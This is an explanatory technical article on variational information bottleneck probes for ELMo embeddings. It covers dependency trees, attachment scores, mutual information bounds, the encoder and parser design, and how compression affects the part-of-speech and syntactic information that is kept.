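# Variational information bottleneck probes: measuring how much linguistic structure contextual embeddings keep

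## What does it mean to measure the linguistic structure in an embedding?

A language model represents each word it reads as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Training produces these numbers without indicating which of them, if any, relate to nouns or subjects. To find out whether the vectors contain grammatical information, researchers freeze the language model and train a probe, a separate and usually small model, to predict some linguistic property from the vectors.

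The variational information bottleneck (VIB) probe is one such tool. In *Specializing Word Embeddings (for Parsing) by Information Bottleneck*, Li and Eisner (2019) passed the vectors of ELMo, a language model from 2018, through a noisy channel and measured how well a parser could still recover the grammar of sentences in nine languages from what came out. They report both parsing scores and amounts of information, and understanding either requires some background on the vectors, the grammar and the units.

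### Embeddings and layers

Older word vectors such as GloVe give each word one fixed vector, so "play" has the same vector in a baseball report and a theatre review. A contextual embedding is a vector that a language model computes for a word in its sentence, so it changes with the sentence. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced ELMo, shows the difference by looking up the nearest neighbours of "play". GloVe returns a mix of "playing", "game", "players" and "football". With ELMo, a sentence about a fielder's spectacular play is matched with another about good fielding, and a sentence about a Broadway play is matched with one about actors and their roles.

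ELMo computes its vectors in layers, and each layer gives its own embedding of every word. Layer 0 uses only the word's characters, so "play" has the same layer-0 vector in every sentence. Layers 1 and 2 are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory. Half of each recurrent layer reads left to right and learns to predict the next word, while the other half reads right to left and learns to predict the previous word. Each half outputs 512 numbers per word, and ELMo joins the two lists end to end, so each recurrent layer gives 1,024 numbers per word. A researcher can apply a probe to any of the three layers.

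Most later models are transformers. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which appeared a few months after ELMo, presented a model with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and a larger version with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. Each layer uses attention, which builds a word's new vector from a weighted mix of the vectors of all the words in the text, with weights computed from the vectors themselves. Every layer of BERT therefore draws on both sides of a word at once, whereas ELMo reads in each direction separately and then joins the outputs. BERT learns by filling in blanks, with 15% of the text picked out for prediction. It also splits rare words into pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000, so one word can have several vectors, and anyone probing for word-level grammar has to decide how to merge them.

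In either kind of model, a word's vector can hold information about its neighbours. Li and Eisner point out that it may describe the next word or the surrounding construction. This is useful for representing syntax, which consists largely of relations between words.

### Dependency trees and their scores

Li and Eisner set out to recover the dependency tree, a parse in which every word except the root links to one head word by a labelled relation. Their trees come from Universal Dependencies (UD), a collection of treebanks (corpora with hand-checked or converted parses) that annotates many languages with the same labels. *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) describes the scheme, which has 17 part-of-speech tags and 37 relation types and roots each tree in one word, normally the main predicate.

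In "She watched the bird with binoculars", where she is the one holding the binoculars, the root is "watched". "She" depends on it as its subject (nsubj in UD's notation) and "bird" as its object (obj). "Binoculars" also depends on "watched", as an oblique (obl), a phrase that modifies the predicate without being its subject or object. "The" depends on "bird" as a determiner, and "with" depends on "binoculars" as a case marker. That last link may surprise readers who learned that prepositions head their phrases. UD prioritizes links between content words because languages differ in their function words. Where English and Swedish use a preposition, Czech may use only a case ending, and the rest of the tree can stay the same.

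Now suppose a parser makes two mistakes. It gives the binoculars to the bird, and it labels "bird" as an indirect object.

| Word | Correct head and relation | Parser's head and relation | Right head? | Right head and relation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | watched, nsubj | watched, nsubj | yes | yes |
| watched | root | root | yes | yes |
| the | bird, det | bird, det | yes | yes |
| bird | watched, obj | watched, iobj | yes | no |
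| with | binoculars, case | binoculars, case | yes | yes |
| binoculars | watched, obl | bird, nmod | no | no |

The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words with the right head, here 5 of 6, or 83.3%. The labelled attachment score (LAS) is the share with both the right head and the right relation, here 4 of 6, or 66.7%, so it can never exceed UAS. The parser that Li and Eisner trained on uncompressed layer-1 ELMo embeddings reached a UAS of 86.8% and a LAS of 82.4% in English. It gave about 13% of words the wrong head, and another 4% or so the right head but the wrong relation.

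Universal Dependencies (UD) has grown from 129 treebanks in 76 languages in the November 2018 release, which Li and Eisner cite, to 339 treebanks in 186 languages in the November 2025 release (Universal Dependencies, *Download UD treebanks*). The May 2026 release contains about 2.3 million sentences and 38 million words (Zeman, 2026, *Universal Dependencies 2.18*).

These trees are a convention. Nivre and colleagues say that many of the special relations, such as those for fixed expressions and punctuation, are "technical devices for encoding flat structures in the form of a tree". A probe that scores 82% agrees with UD's annotators 82% of the time, and some of its errors will concern annotation conventions that matter little to any theory of grammar.

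### Probes, and why accuracy is an awkward measure

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method. A trained model f processes a sentence x and produces vectors f_l(x) at layer l. A second model g, the probe, is then trained on a labeled corpus to predict a property z, such as part-of-speech tags, from those vectors. The simplest probe is linear, which means it multiplies the vector by a table of learned weights, adds a constant, and picks the tag with the highest total. Linear probes are still among the most widely used methods for reading concepts out of language models, according to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026).

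A probe in the stricter sense leaves the model unchanged, but some recent work uses the word more loosely. In *Probing the Dynamics of Syntactic Ability Acquisition Throughout LLM Pretraining*, Matsuda and Asahara (2026) studied the language model OLMo-2 at 24 stages of its training, using 33 UD languages. Their "LoRA probing" fine-tunes the model with a lightweight add-on and instructs it to parse step by step.

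Accuracy, the obvious way to report a probe's result, has no natural zero, so the number alone doesn't show whether a result is high or low. Belinkov illustrates this with an imagined experiment that scores 87.8. Guessing the most common tag for every word already gets some of them right. A probe on a network with random weights does better still, because a classifier can decode a good deal even from random features. The ceiling might be human performance, the best published system, or a model built for the task from scratch, and these can differ. Accuracies also don't compare across tasks. Picking one of 17 tags is a different problem from picking a word's head in a thirty-word sentence, even if a probe scores 87.8 on both.

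A second worry is that a high score may show only that a strong probe has learned the task, not that the representation encodes linguistic structure. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raise this question in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still treats it as an open problem.

### Counting information

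Information theory at least supplies a zero and a common unit. The entropy of a variable A measures how uncertain one is about A before seeing any evidence:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

where the sum runs over the possible values of A. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has ln 2 = 0.693 nats of entropy, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325, and a two-headed coin has none.

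The conditional entropy H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, once one knows B. To get it, work out the entropy of A separately for each value of B, then average, giving each value the weight of how often it turns up. Mutual information is the drop from one to the other:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

The mutual information between A and B is zero when B provides no information about A, cannot exceed the entropy H(A), and is the same if A and B are swapped. Li and Eisner use mutual information, which doesn't change when an embedding is rescaled. The entropy of an embedding does change, because embeddings are continuous.

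The last quantity, KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln (p(a)/q(a))

The KL divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is never negative, and it is zero only if p and q are identical. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the divergence from a fair coin is 0.368 nats. In the other direction it is 0.511 nats, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. The mutual information I(A;B) is the KL divergence of the distribution of A given B from the distribution of A alone, averaged over the values of B. The VIB probe uses a KL divergence of this sort to penalize information.

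In the 254,000-word English treebank that Li and Eisner describe, the entropy H(A) of a word's UD part-of-speech tag A is 2.494 nats, about the same uncertainty as a choice among 12 equally likely tags. If all 17 tags were equally common, H(A) would be ln 17, or 2.833 nats. Knowing the word type, meaning the word itself with no information about its sentence, reduces the entropy to 0.216 nats. Word identity therefore supplies 2.494 − 0.216 = 2.278 nats, or 91% of the information about the tag. Context can add at most the remaining 0.216 nats, whatever model reads it.

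That remainder is about what one would see if 31% of the words in running text were equally likely to have either of two tags and every other word had only one possible tag. If the remainder comes from plain counts, it is, if anything, too low, because a word that occurs once in a treebank can have only one tag there. English leaves more uncertainty for context to resolve than the other eight languages do. In Russian, only 0.049 of 2.132 nats remain once the word is known, though the Russian treebank is the smallest of the nine, so the problem of rare words should be worst there.

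A high tagging score may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems that embeddings encode grammatical category. Peters and colleagues got 97.3% accuracy from a linear classifier on ELMo's layer 1 and 96.8% on layer 2, but much of that accuracy could come from word identity. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map the embedding of "walk" to "verb" regardless of the word's role in the sentence. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a probe for grammatical category may be identifying the word and getting the category as a by-product. Predicting a dependency tree is a harder test because "bird" is nearly always a noun, but whether it is a subject or an object, and of which verb, depends on the rest of the sentence.

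Probes connect to these quantities through their training loss, the average of −ln of the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer. Zhu and Rudzicz showed in 2020, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) recounts, that this loss splits into parts. For a tag A and an embedding X,

loss = H(A) − I(A;X) + the probe's own error

where the error is the average KL divergence between the true distribution of tags given the embedding and the distribution that the probe outputs. Since the error cannot be negative, H(A) minus the loss is a lower bound on the information in the embedding. Suppose a probe on the English data had a loss of 0.15 nats. It would have found at least 2.344 nats about the tag. That is 0.066 more than word identity can supply, so the embedding must hold something about context. But the 0.15 that is left over could be missing from the embedding, or it could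 be there and the probe has failed to find it.

### What "survives" can mean

The claim that an embedding keeps syntax may mean only that the mutual information I(X;Y) between the embeddings X and the parse Y is large. This is a weak claim, because mutual information does not depend on how hard the syntax is to extract. A plain copy of the sentence would also have high mutual information with the parse, since the sentence determines the parse about as well as anything can. Hewitt and Liang note that an expressive enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a lossless representation.

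A stronger claim is that the structure is easy to extract. Whether this is true depends on the class of probe, so any result is relative to that class. Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about a representation's quality are hard to support, but that good controls make it possible to compare how extractable a property is.

The strongest claim is that the language model uses the structure to predict words. A probing score cannot establish this without an intervention, and the evidence from interventions is mixed. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) adjusted a model's internal vectors in the direction a probe indicated, and the model's subject–verb agreement improved. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as parts of speech and dependency relations from a model's vectors, and found that removing a property with a high probing score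 did not necessarily make word prediction much worse.

Newer models show the same gap between what a probe can recover from the vectors and what shapes the model's output. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), a linear readout often recovers a concept's parent category from the vectors of Qwen3 14B with reasonable accuracy, but the directions it uses only weakly affect the words the model predicts. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a starker case, in which a linear probe on a model's final layer picked out the right answer in 73.9% of the trials the model had answered wrong, 37 times the chance rate.

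Li and Eisner's probe gives evidence about whether linguistic information is present in an embedding and can be extracted. Information counts only if a particular parser can turn it into a correct tree, which is a stricter requirement than mutual information alone. The probe doesn't show whether ELMo itself needs that information, because Li and Eisner never put the compressed vectors back into ELMo to see if its word predictions got worse.

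## How does a variational information bottleneck probe work?

A VIB probe compresses each embedding into a noisy code and trains a parser to recover the dependency tree from the code alone. The training loss is the sum of the parser's error and a penalty for the information in the code. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) introduced this penalty in *The information bottleneck method* to define which part of a signal is relevant. In their speech example, a transcript has far less entropy than the sound wave, so an engineer can compress a recording heavily without losing any of the words. The transcript determines which parts of the recording are relevant, just as the dependency tree determines which parts of the embeddings are relevant in Li and Eisner's probe.

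### The bottleneck objective

Let X be the embeddings of a sentence, Y its dependency tree and T the compressed code. An encoder produces the code by a random rule p(t|x), which gives the probability of each code t for a sentence x. The best encoder is the one that minimizes

L = −I(Y;T) + β I(X;T)

The first term rewards information about the parse, and the second, weighted by β, penalizes information about the embeddings. At β = 0.01, keeping one more nat of information about the embeddings improves the objective if it adds more than 0.01 nats of information about the parse.

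Tishby and colleagues put β on the other term, minimizing I(X;T) − β I(Y;T), so a large β in their paper means weak compression. A β of 100 there corresponds to 0.01 here.

The encoder has no access to the parse Y, so the code T cannot contain more information about Y than the embeddings X do, and I(Y;T) can never exceed I(X;T). Useful values of β are therefore below 1. At 1 or above, the penalty βI(X;T) is at least as large as I(Y;T), so an empty code is at least as good as any other. Li and Eisner tried powers of ten from 0.000001 to 10, and their two largest settings, 1 and 10, fall in this range.

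Tishby and colleagues also worked out what the best code looks like. With β placed as it is here, their solution is

p(t|x) = (p(t)/Z) · exp(−KL(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)) / β)

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. A code t is likely for a sentence x if the parses that t suggests match the parses that x suggests. Two inputs with the same implications for Y get the same codes, however much they differ in other ways. Unfortunately p(y|t) on the right-hand side depends on the encoder, which is what the formula is supposed to deliver. Tishby and colleagues therefore solved it by iteration, updating each distribution in turn while holding the others fixed.

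### Why noise removes information

The usual way to compress a vector is to reduce its number of dimensions. A deterministic encoder loses information only when it maps different inputs to the same output, and using fewer dimensions is meant to force this. But this doesn't guarantee any loss, because a real number has unlimited decimal places, so one noise-free number could in principle give every sentence in a treebank its own code.

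Noise removes information in another way. If the encoder maps "bird" to a cloud of possible codes and "dog" to a cloud that overlaps it almost completely, nobody can tell from a sampled code which of the two words produced it. For one code dimension with Gaussian noise, the information that gets through is at most

½ ln(1 + S/N)

where S is the variance of the signal across words and N is the variance of the noise. A signal three times as strong as the noise can carry ½ ln 4 = 0.693 nats, the same as a coin flip. Suppose instead that a code has 256 dimensions and the signal in each is only a fiftieth as strong as the noise. All 256 together carry at most 2.53 nats, which is about the entropy of a single part-of-speech tag in English.

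A code can have many dimensions and still hold very little information. Li and Eisner prefer a noisy high-dimensional code because the amount of information can vary from word to word as long as the average stays low. For example, a parser may need only the part of speech of an adjective, but the number and transitivity of a verb, and the identity of a preposition to attach it.

### Why nobody can compute the objective exactly

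Both terms of the objective involve a distribution that is well defined but out of reach. The information in the code is

I(X;T) = E[ln (p(t|x) / p(t))]

where E stands for the average over sentences, their parses and the random codes. The numerator is easy, since it is the encoder's own output. The denominator p(t) is the probability of the code across all sentences. To get it for even one code, one would have to run the encoder on every sentence in the treebank and average.

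The information about the parse is

I(Y;T) = E[ln (p(y|t) / p(y))]

and here p(y|t) is the trouble. It is the probability of a parse given only the code, so it requires a sum over all the sentences that could have produced that code. As Li and Eisner note, the sentences that contribute most to the sum might not appear in any corpus.

According to Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, the calculation is feasible only if X, Y and T are all discrete, as in the original method, or jointly Gaussian. Embeddings and parses fit neither case. Alemi and colleagues proposed replacing each distribution that can't be computed with one that a network can learn, in such a way that the direction of the error is known. Li and Eisner adopted this solution. The learned distribution is called a variational approximation, hence the V in VIB.

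### The two bounds

Start with I(X;T). Choose any convenient distribution r(t) over codes, then multiply and divide by it inside the logarithm:

I(X;T) = E[ln (p(t|x) / r(t))] − E[ln (p(t) / r(t))]

The first average is the KL divergence of each sentence's code distribution from r, averaged over sentences. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, note that it often goes by the name of the rate, R. The second average is the KL divergence of the true distribution of codes from r. Therefore

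I(X;T) = R − KL(p(t)‖r(t))

A KL divergence is never negative, so R is an upper bound on I(X;T). The two are equal only if r(t) is the true distribution p(t), and Tishby and colleagues prove that this choice of r minimizes R.

The same trick works on I(Y;T), with the inequality reversed. Separate out the entropy of the parses:

I(Y;T) = H(Y) + E[ln p(y|t)]

Now replace p(y|t) with a decoder q(y|t), a parser that takes in a code and outputs a probability for each tree. Write D for the parser's average loss, E[−ln q(y|t)]. Swapping one distribution for the other changes the average by a KL divergence, so

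I(Y;T) = H(Y) − D + E[KL(p(y|t)‖q(y|t))]

Dropping the last term can only make the right-hand side smaller, so H(Y) − D is a lower bound on I(Y;T). Zhu and Rudzicz derived the same split of the loss for ordinary probes, with the embedding in place of the code.

| Quantity | Estimate | Direction of error | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(X;T), information about the embeddings | R, the rate | too high | KL(p(t)‖r(t)) |
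| I(Y;T), information about the parse | H(Y) − D | too low | average KL(p(y\|t)‖q(y\|t)) |

Nothing in training can change H(Y), because it belongs to the treebank. What remains to minimize is

J = D + β R

Up to the constant H(Y), J is an upper bound on the bottleneck objective L. Using r overestimates how much information the code keeps about the embeddings, and using the parser underestimates how much it keeps about the parse. Improving r or the parser narrows the gap between J and L. But the encoder is also trained on J, and it can narrow the gap by producing codes that suit this particular r and parser. The learned code therefore depends partly on the two approximations.

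Without H(Y), one cannot convert the parser's loss into an amount of information in nats. Poole and colleagues point out that one can still compare codes, since the unknown entropy is the same for all of them. The lower bound must be computed on data the parser was not trained on. A parser that has memorized its training sentences can have a very low loss on them, so H(Y) − D on the training set may be larger than the true I(Y;T).

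The parser uses only the code t, as if t contained everything in the embeddings that matters for the parse. *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck* (2019) describes this as a second independence condition that the deep information bottleneck adds to the original assumption that T depends on Y only through X. Both conditions can hold only if the code has lost nothing relevant to the parse, which is usually false under compression. The bound on I(Y;T) still holds because it uses q(y|t) as an approximation to p(y|t) and never requires p(y|t) to equal p(y|x).

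Alemi and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, with a 256-dimensional code and a linear classifier as the decoder. The error rate was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. Identifying one of ten digits takes at most 3.3 bits, but their best codes had a rate of roughly 10 to 100 bits, so even a well-tuned bottleneck can have a rate several times higher than the task requires.

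### The encoder

Li and Eisner (2019) applied this method to parsing. Their encoder processes each ELMo vector, from layer 1 or layer 2, independently of its neighbours, so any context in a word's code must already have been in that word's vector. The mathematics would also work with an encoder that reads the whole sentence, but they wanted to find the syntactic information in each individual embedding.

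The encoder is a small neural network with one hidden layer and a tanh function, which squashes each hidden value to between −1 and 1. For a code of d dimensions, it outputs 2d numbers. The first d are the means of the code. The network squares the other d to get the variances, so they can't be negative. With 1,024 inputs and d = 256, the encoder has about 790,000 weights, far fewer than fine-tuning a whole language model would involve. Li and Eisner tried codes of 5, 32, 256 and 512 dimensions.

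The code for a word is a random draw from the Gaussian distribution with these means and variances. The noise is independent across dimensions. In pilot experiments, Li and Eisner also allowed correlated noise, but training became numerically unstable.

A random draw creates a difficulty for training, which relies on working out how a small change in each weight would change the loss. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, dealt with it by moving the randomness outside the network. Instead of drawing t directly, one draws ε from a standard normal distribution and computes

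t = μ + σε

The reparametrization trick computes the code as t = μ + σε, where the mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the encoder and ε is a random draw. If μ is 1, σ is 0.5 and ε is −0.4, then t is 0.8. With ε held fixed, raising μ by 0.01 raises t to 0.81, and raising σ by 0.01 instead lowers t to 0.796. The code is still random, but because it is now computed from the encoder's outputs by ordinary arithmetic, the training signal can pass from the parser back to the encoder.

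### What one code dimension costs

The rate R has an exact formula when the distributions are Gaussian. Kingma and Welling give it for the case where r is a standard normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. A code dimension with mean μ and variance σ² then costs

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25 give ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.818 nats, while a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 give zero.

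| Mean | Variance | KL cost (nats) | Added to the loss at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.818 | 0.0082 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.0050 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.318 | 0.0032 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Training penalizes a dimension if its mean moves away from 0 or its noise shrinks, but the dimension needs both to send a clear signal. If it doesn't help the parser, nothing offsets the penalty, so training switches the dimension off by pushing its mean towards 0 and its variance towards 1 for every word. The parser still receives a number from that dimension, but the number is noise with the same distribution for every word.

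Whether keeping a dimension lowers the loss depends on β. At β = 0.01, the dimension adds a penalty of only 0.0082, which is offset if the parser's probability of a correct answer rises from 90% to a little over 90.7%. At β = 1, the penalty is the full 0.818 nats, and no improvement from 90% could offset it, since even reaching 100% would reduce the loss by only 0.105. The dimension would have to raise the probability from 44% to 100%. These penalties are for one word, and the loss adds them up over all the dimensions and all the words in the sentence.

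### Learning the reference distribution

Alemi and colleagues fixed r at a standard normal, whereas Li and Eisner learn its mean and variance for each code dimension. These values are the same for every word, and training adjusts them to make R as small as possible. *InfoCons* (2025), which looks for the critical parts of three-dimensional point clouds, derives the same two bounds, also with a learnable r.

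When r is learned, a dimension is switched off if its distribution matches r for every word, even if r is not a standard normal. If an encoder outputs a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25 for every word, the code contains no information, since it has the same distribution for "bird" and "watched". The penalty against a standard normal is still 0.818 nats, all of it error in the bound. A learned r would also have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, which would reduce the penalty to zero. Against that r, a code with mean 0 and variance 1 would have a penalty of 2.81 nats.

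A learned r still cannot match every distribution of codes. Suppose half of all words are nouns, and one code dimension has a mean of 1 for nouns and −1 for all other words, with a variance of 0.25 in both cases. Pooled over all words, the codes have mean 0 and variance 1.25, so the best Gaussian r has that mean and variance too. The rate is then 0.805 nats. But this dimension depends only on whether the word is a noun, so it can carry at most 0.693 nats of information about the word. The rate is too high because a Gaussian has a single peak and cannot match the two peaks of the pooled codes.

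The excess grows much larger if the encoder copies the same signal into several dimensions. With ten copies of the noun signal, the rate is 8.05 nats, while the information is still at most 0.693 nats. Li and Eisner's r treats the dimensions as independent, so each copy adds its full rate. It also treats the words of a sentence as independent, so any regularity in the sequence of codes, such as nouns tending to follow determiners, adds to the excess. Training discourages this sort of repetition, but only weakly when β is low.

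### Discrete tags

Li and Eisner also built a version in which the code for each word is one of k tags, with k set to 32, 64 or 128. The encoder has 512 hidden units and outputs a probability for each tag. A choice among 64 tags can carry at most ln 64 = 4.16 nats, so the size of the tag set limits the information whatever the value of β. For a single word, r can match the true tag frequencies exactly, so the only remaining source of error is the dependence between words.

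The reparametrization trick does not carry over directly, because a choice among tags jumps from one to another and has no slope. Li and Eisner used the method from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. To draw a tag exactly, one can add a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the log-probability of each tag and take the largest total. Jang and colleagues replace "take the largest" with a smooth weighting:

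weight of tag j = exp((ln π_j + g_j)/τ) / Σ_m exp((ln π_m + g_m)/τ)

Here π_j is the probability of tag j, g_j is its Gumbel noise, and τ is a temperature. When τ is near zero, almost all the weight falls on one tag, but the training signal is erratic. Raising τ steadies the signal but makes the sample a blend of many tags. Li and Eisner start at τ = 5 and multiply it by e^(−0.1) after each epoch (one pass through the training data) until it reaches 0.5 at epoch 25 of 50. At test time they draw ordinary discrete tags.

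Blending tags weakens the guarantee during training, because a blend is a list of real numbers and can carry more information than a single tag, while the KL term is still computed for single tags. Jang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in one of their image models, where the training loss is not strictly a bound if the samples are not discrete. The bounds apply again at test time, when the tags are discrete.

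### The penalty on context

A code that helps the parser could be mostly about a word's neighbours. Li and Eisner wanted the code for a word to be interpretable as a description of that word. They wanted it to tell the noun "play" from the verb "play", but to get most of its information from the word itself. They therefore added a third term to the objective:

γ Σ_i I(T_i; X | X̂_i)

T_i is the code for word i, and X̂_i is that word's layer-0 vector, which ELMo computes from spelling alone. The conditional mutual information measures how much the rest of the sentence adds to the code once the word type is known. It would be zero for "play" if that word's code were the same in every sentence.

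Li and Eisner also approximate this term so that it can be computed. They train a type encoder s(t_i|x̂_i), which has the same design as the main encoder, to predict the code from the layer-0 vector. The penalty is the average of KL(p(t_i|x_i)‖s(t_i|x̂_i)), which measures how far the code distribution in this sentence is from the one predicted from the word's spelling. By the same argument as for r, the penalty overestimates the contextual information, here by the average of KL(p(t_i|x̂_i)‖s(t_i|x̂_i)). The type encoder is not used to parse new sentences.

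The full training loss is

J = E[−ln q(y|t)] + β E[KL(p(t|x)‖r(t))] + γ Σ_i E[KL(p(t_i|x_i)‖s(t_i|x̂_i))]

With γ set to zero, Li and Eisner found that context contributed about 3.5 of the roughly 50 nats in a word's code. They concluded that the codes were already fairly local and that raising γ made little qualitative difference, though they thought it might matter for BERT.

The 50 nats, however, cannot be the true amount of information, which is the sum of what the word type and the context contribute. The largest of the nine treebanks has 549,000 tokens, so it has at most 549,000 different words, and identifying one of them takes at most ln 549,000 = 13.2 nats. Adding 3.5 nats for context gives a ceiling of 16.7. The 50 nats is a rate, which is an upper bound on the information, and at least two-thirds of it must be error, probably of the kind that arises when a code repeats itself across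 dimensions. Context could therefore account for much more than the 7% that the two figures suggest. But the 3.5 nats is also an upper bound, so context's true share could be small, and the comparison doesn't show how local the codes are.

In their experiments, Li and Eisner always set γ equal to β to keep the design simple. Information from context therefore counts twice, once in the total and once in the contextual part. Each nat about the word type adds β to the penalty, and each nat about context adds 2β, even though context includes some of the information one would most expect a parser to need.

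### The decoder

The decoder is a full dependency parser from *Deep Biaffine Attention for Neural Dependency Parsing* (Dozat and Manning, 2016). It first runs a BiLSTM, a two-way recurrent network like ELMo's upper layers, over the codes, so its output for each word draws on the whole sentence. Small neural networks then turn each output into two shorter vectors, one describing the word as a possible head and the other as a possible dependent.

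The parser gives every pair of words a score for the claim that word j is the head of word i:

score(i, j) = h_jᵀ U d_i + h_jᵀ u

h_j is the head vector of word j, d_i is the dependent vector of word i, and the matrix U and the vector u are learned. The first part measures how well the two words fit together. The second depends only on j and reflects how likely that word is to have dependents, which is high for a verb and low for a determiner. In "She watched the bird with binoculars", the parser would compare the scores of "watched" and "bird" as heads of "binoculars". A similar classifier then picks the relation label for each pair.

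Li and Eisner add up the scores of a tree's links and make the tree's probability, q(y|t), proportional to the exponential of that sum. Calculating the probability exactly requires dividing by the total of these exponentials over all possible trees. A known theorem makes that feasible, but the AllenNLP code they used only approximates the probability during training. At test time, the code finds the highest-scoring tree exactly.

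Dozat and Manning's parser reached a UAS of 95.7% and a LAS of 94.1% on the standard English benchmark of the time, with conventional word vectors as input. Such a strong decoder keeps the lower bound on I(Y;T) fairly tight, but it can also infer some of the syntax itself, which makes it harder to tell whether the structure came from the embeddings or the decoder.

### Training

Li and Eisner train the encoder in even-numbered epochs and the parser, r and the type encoder in odd-numbered epochs. The odd epochs tighten the bounds for the current encoder, and the even epochs use those bounds to improve it. Tishby and colleagues also alternate between updates, but they update each distribution with an exact formula, whereas Li and Eisner take small gradient steps with the Adam optimizer.

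Only the parser's loss has to be estimated from random samples, because the KL terms have exact formulas. For each training sentence, Li and Eisner average over five independent draws of the code, which makes the training signal less noisy. Kingma and Welling had found that one draw per example was enough with batches of 100, but Li and Eisner's batches have only 20 sentences. Training on 10,000 sentences takes about 100 seconds per epoch on one GPU, so 50 epochs would take under an hour and a half.

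To parse a new sentence, the probe draws one code for each word and finds the best tree for those codes. Averaging the parser's probabilities over many draws would be better in principle, but finding the best tree under that average is computationally hard.

For the continuous code, the training loop is as follows:

1. Freeze ELMo. Choose β, γ and the code size d, and draw the starting weights of the encoder, the parser, r and the type encoder at random.
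2. Take 20 sentences with their UD trees and compute the ELMo vector x_i and the layer-0 vector x̂_i of every word.
3. Run the encoder on each x_i separately to get a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each code dimension.
4. Draw ε five times for each word and compute t = μ + σε, which gives five coded versions of each sentence.
5. Run the parser on each version and average −ln q(y|t) for the correct tree y.
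6. Compute the KL divergence of each word's code distribution from r and multiply by β. Compute its divergence from the type encoder's prediction and multiply by γ. Add both to the parser's loss.
7. Work out the gradient of the total. In an even epoch, update only the encoder. In an odd epoch, update only the parser, r and the type encoder.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 over the whole treebank for 50 epochs.

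## What is lost as the compression is made stronger?

Each training run produces a code for one value of β. To see what compression removes, Li and Eisner trained English probes with β at 10, 1, and so on down to 0.000001. For each probe, they recorded the code's information about the embeddings, I(X;T), its information about the parse, I(Y;T), and the LAS.

### The trade-off curves

As β falls, I(X;T), I(Y;T) and LAS all rise at first, then I(Y;T) and LAS level off while I(X;T) keeps growing. For a 256-dimensional code, the reported I(X;T) at β = 1 is 0.069 nats per word, or about 0.1 bits, so the code is almost empty, as the theory predicts for that setting. At β = 0.001, I(X;T) is 24.3 nats per word.

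The value of β indicates how flat the curve has become. If training reaches its optimum at β = 0.001, the last nat in the code improves the parser's predictions by only about 0.001 nats, or 0.002 if that nat comes from context.

The number of dimensions matters little. Li and Eisner found that a code of 5 numbers per word did about as well as one of 256 at equal I(X;T). The larger code has to be noisier to carry the same total information. If 24.3 nats are split equally, each of 5 dimensions needs a signal about 17,000 times as strong as the noise, while each of 256 dimensions needs a signal only a fifth as strong as the noise. The smaller code also makes parsing much faster on an ordinary processor.

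When compression is weak, the parser does better on the training sentences than on the test sentences. The code for "binoculars" in one training sentence is then a small cloud that hardly overlaps with any other, so the parser can recognize it in every epoch and memorize the word's head, which doesn't help with new sentences. Stronger compression makes the clouds overlap, and since the noise is different at every draw, the parser gains only from regularities that many words share. Some compression can therefore improve parsing on new sentences even though it removes information.

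### What the codes keep

To see which information the codes contain, Li and Eisner froze the trained encoder and trained a classifier to predict each word's UD part-of-speech tag from its code. Neither ELMo nor the probe had used these tags in training. With 64 discrete tags and β = 0.001, the codes kept 71% of the part-of-speech information on average across nine languages. The figure was about 80% in Spanish and French and under 60% in Chinese.

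In English, the word itself supplies 91% of the information about its part of speech, so 71% is low. The code is large enough to hold more, since 64 tags can carry up to 4.16 nats and the part of speech has only about 2.5 nats of entropy. A more likely explanation is that the parser has no use for some of UD's distinctions. When Li and Eisner plotted the continuous codes in two dimensions, most parts of speech formed clear clusters, but common nouns and proper nouns overlapped. Both can be subjects or objects and can take determiners and adjectives, as in "The Daily Tribune".

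The 71% may also be an underestimate. The classifier reads one code at a time, whereas the parser can also use the neighbouring codes. And in English the classifier did best at β = 0.01, ten times the penalty used for the 71% figure.

The classifier's error rate rises on either side of that value. It rises under stronger compression because the code loses part-of-speech information, and under weaker compression because so many other details remain in the code that the classifier overfits its training data. The rise under weak compression therefore shows that a classifier with limited data makes worse use of the part-of-speech information, not that the code has lost it.

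The codes also preserve some distinctions that UD's part-of-speech tags don't make. Under moderate compression, a classifier given only a verb's code distinguished transitive English verbs (those with an object) from intransitive ones with 0.87 accuracy. How good this is depends on how common each kind is. If 65% of the verbs were transitive, always answering "transitive" would score 0.65.

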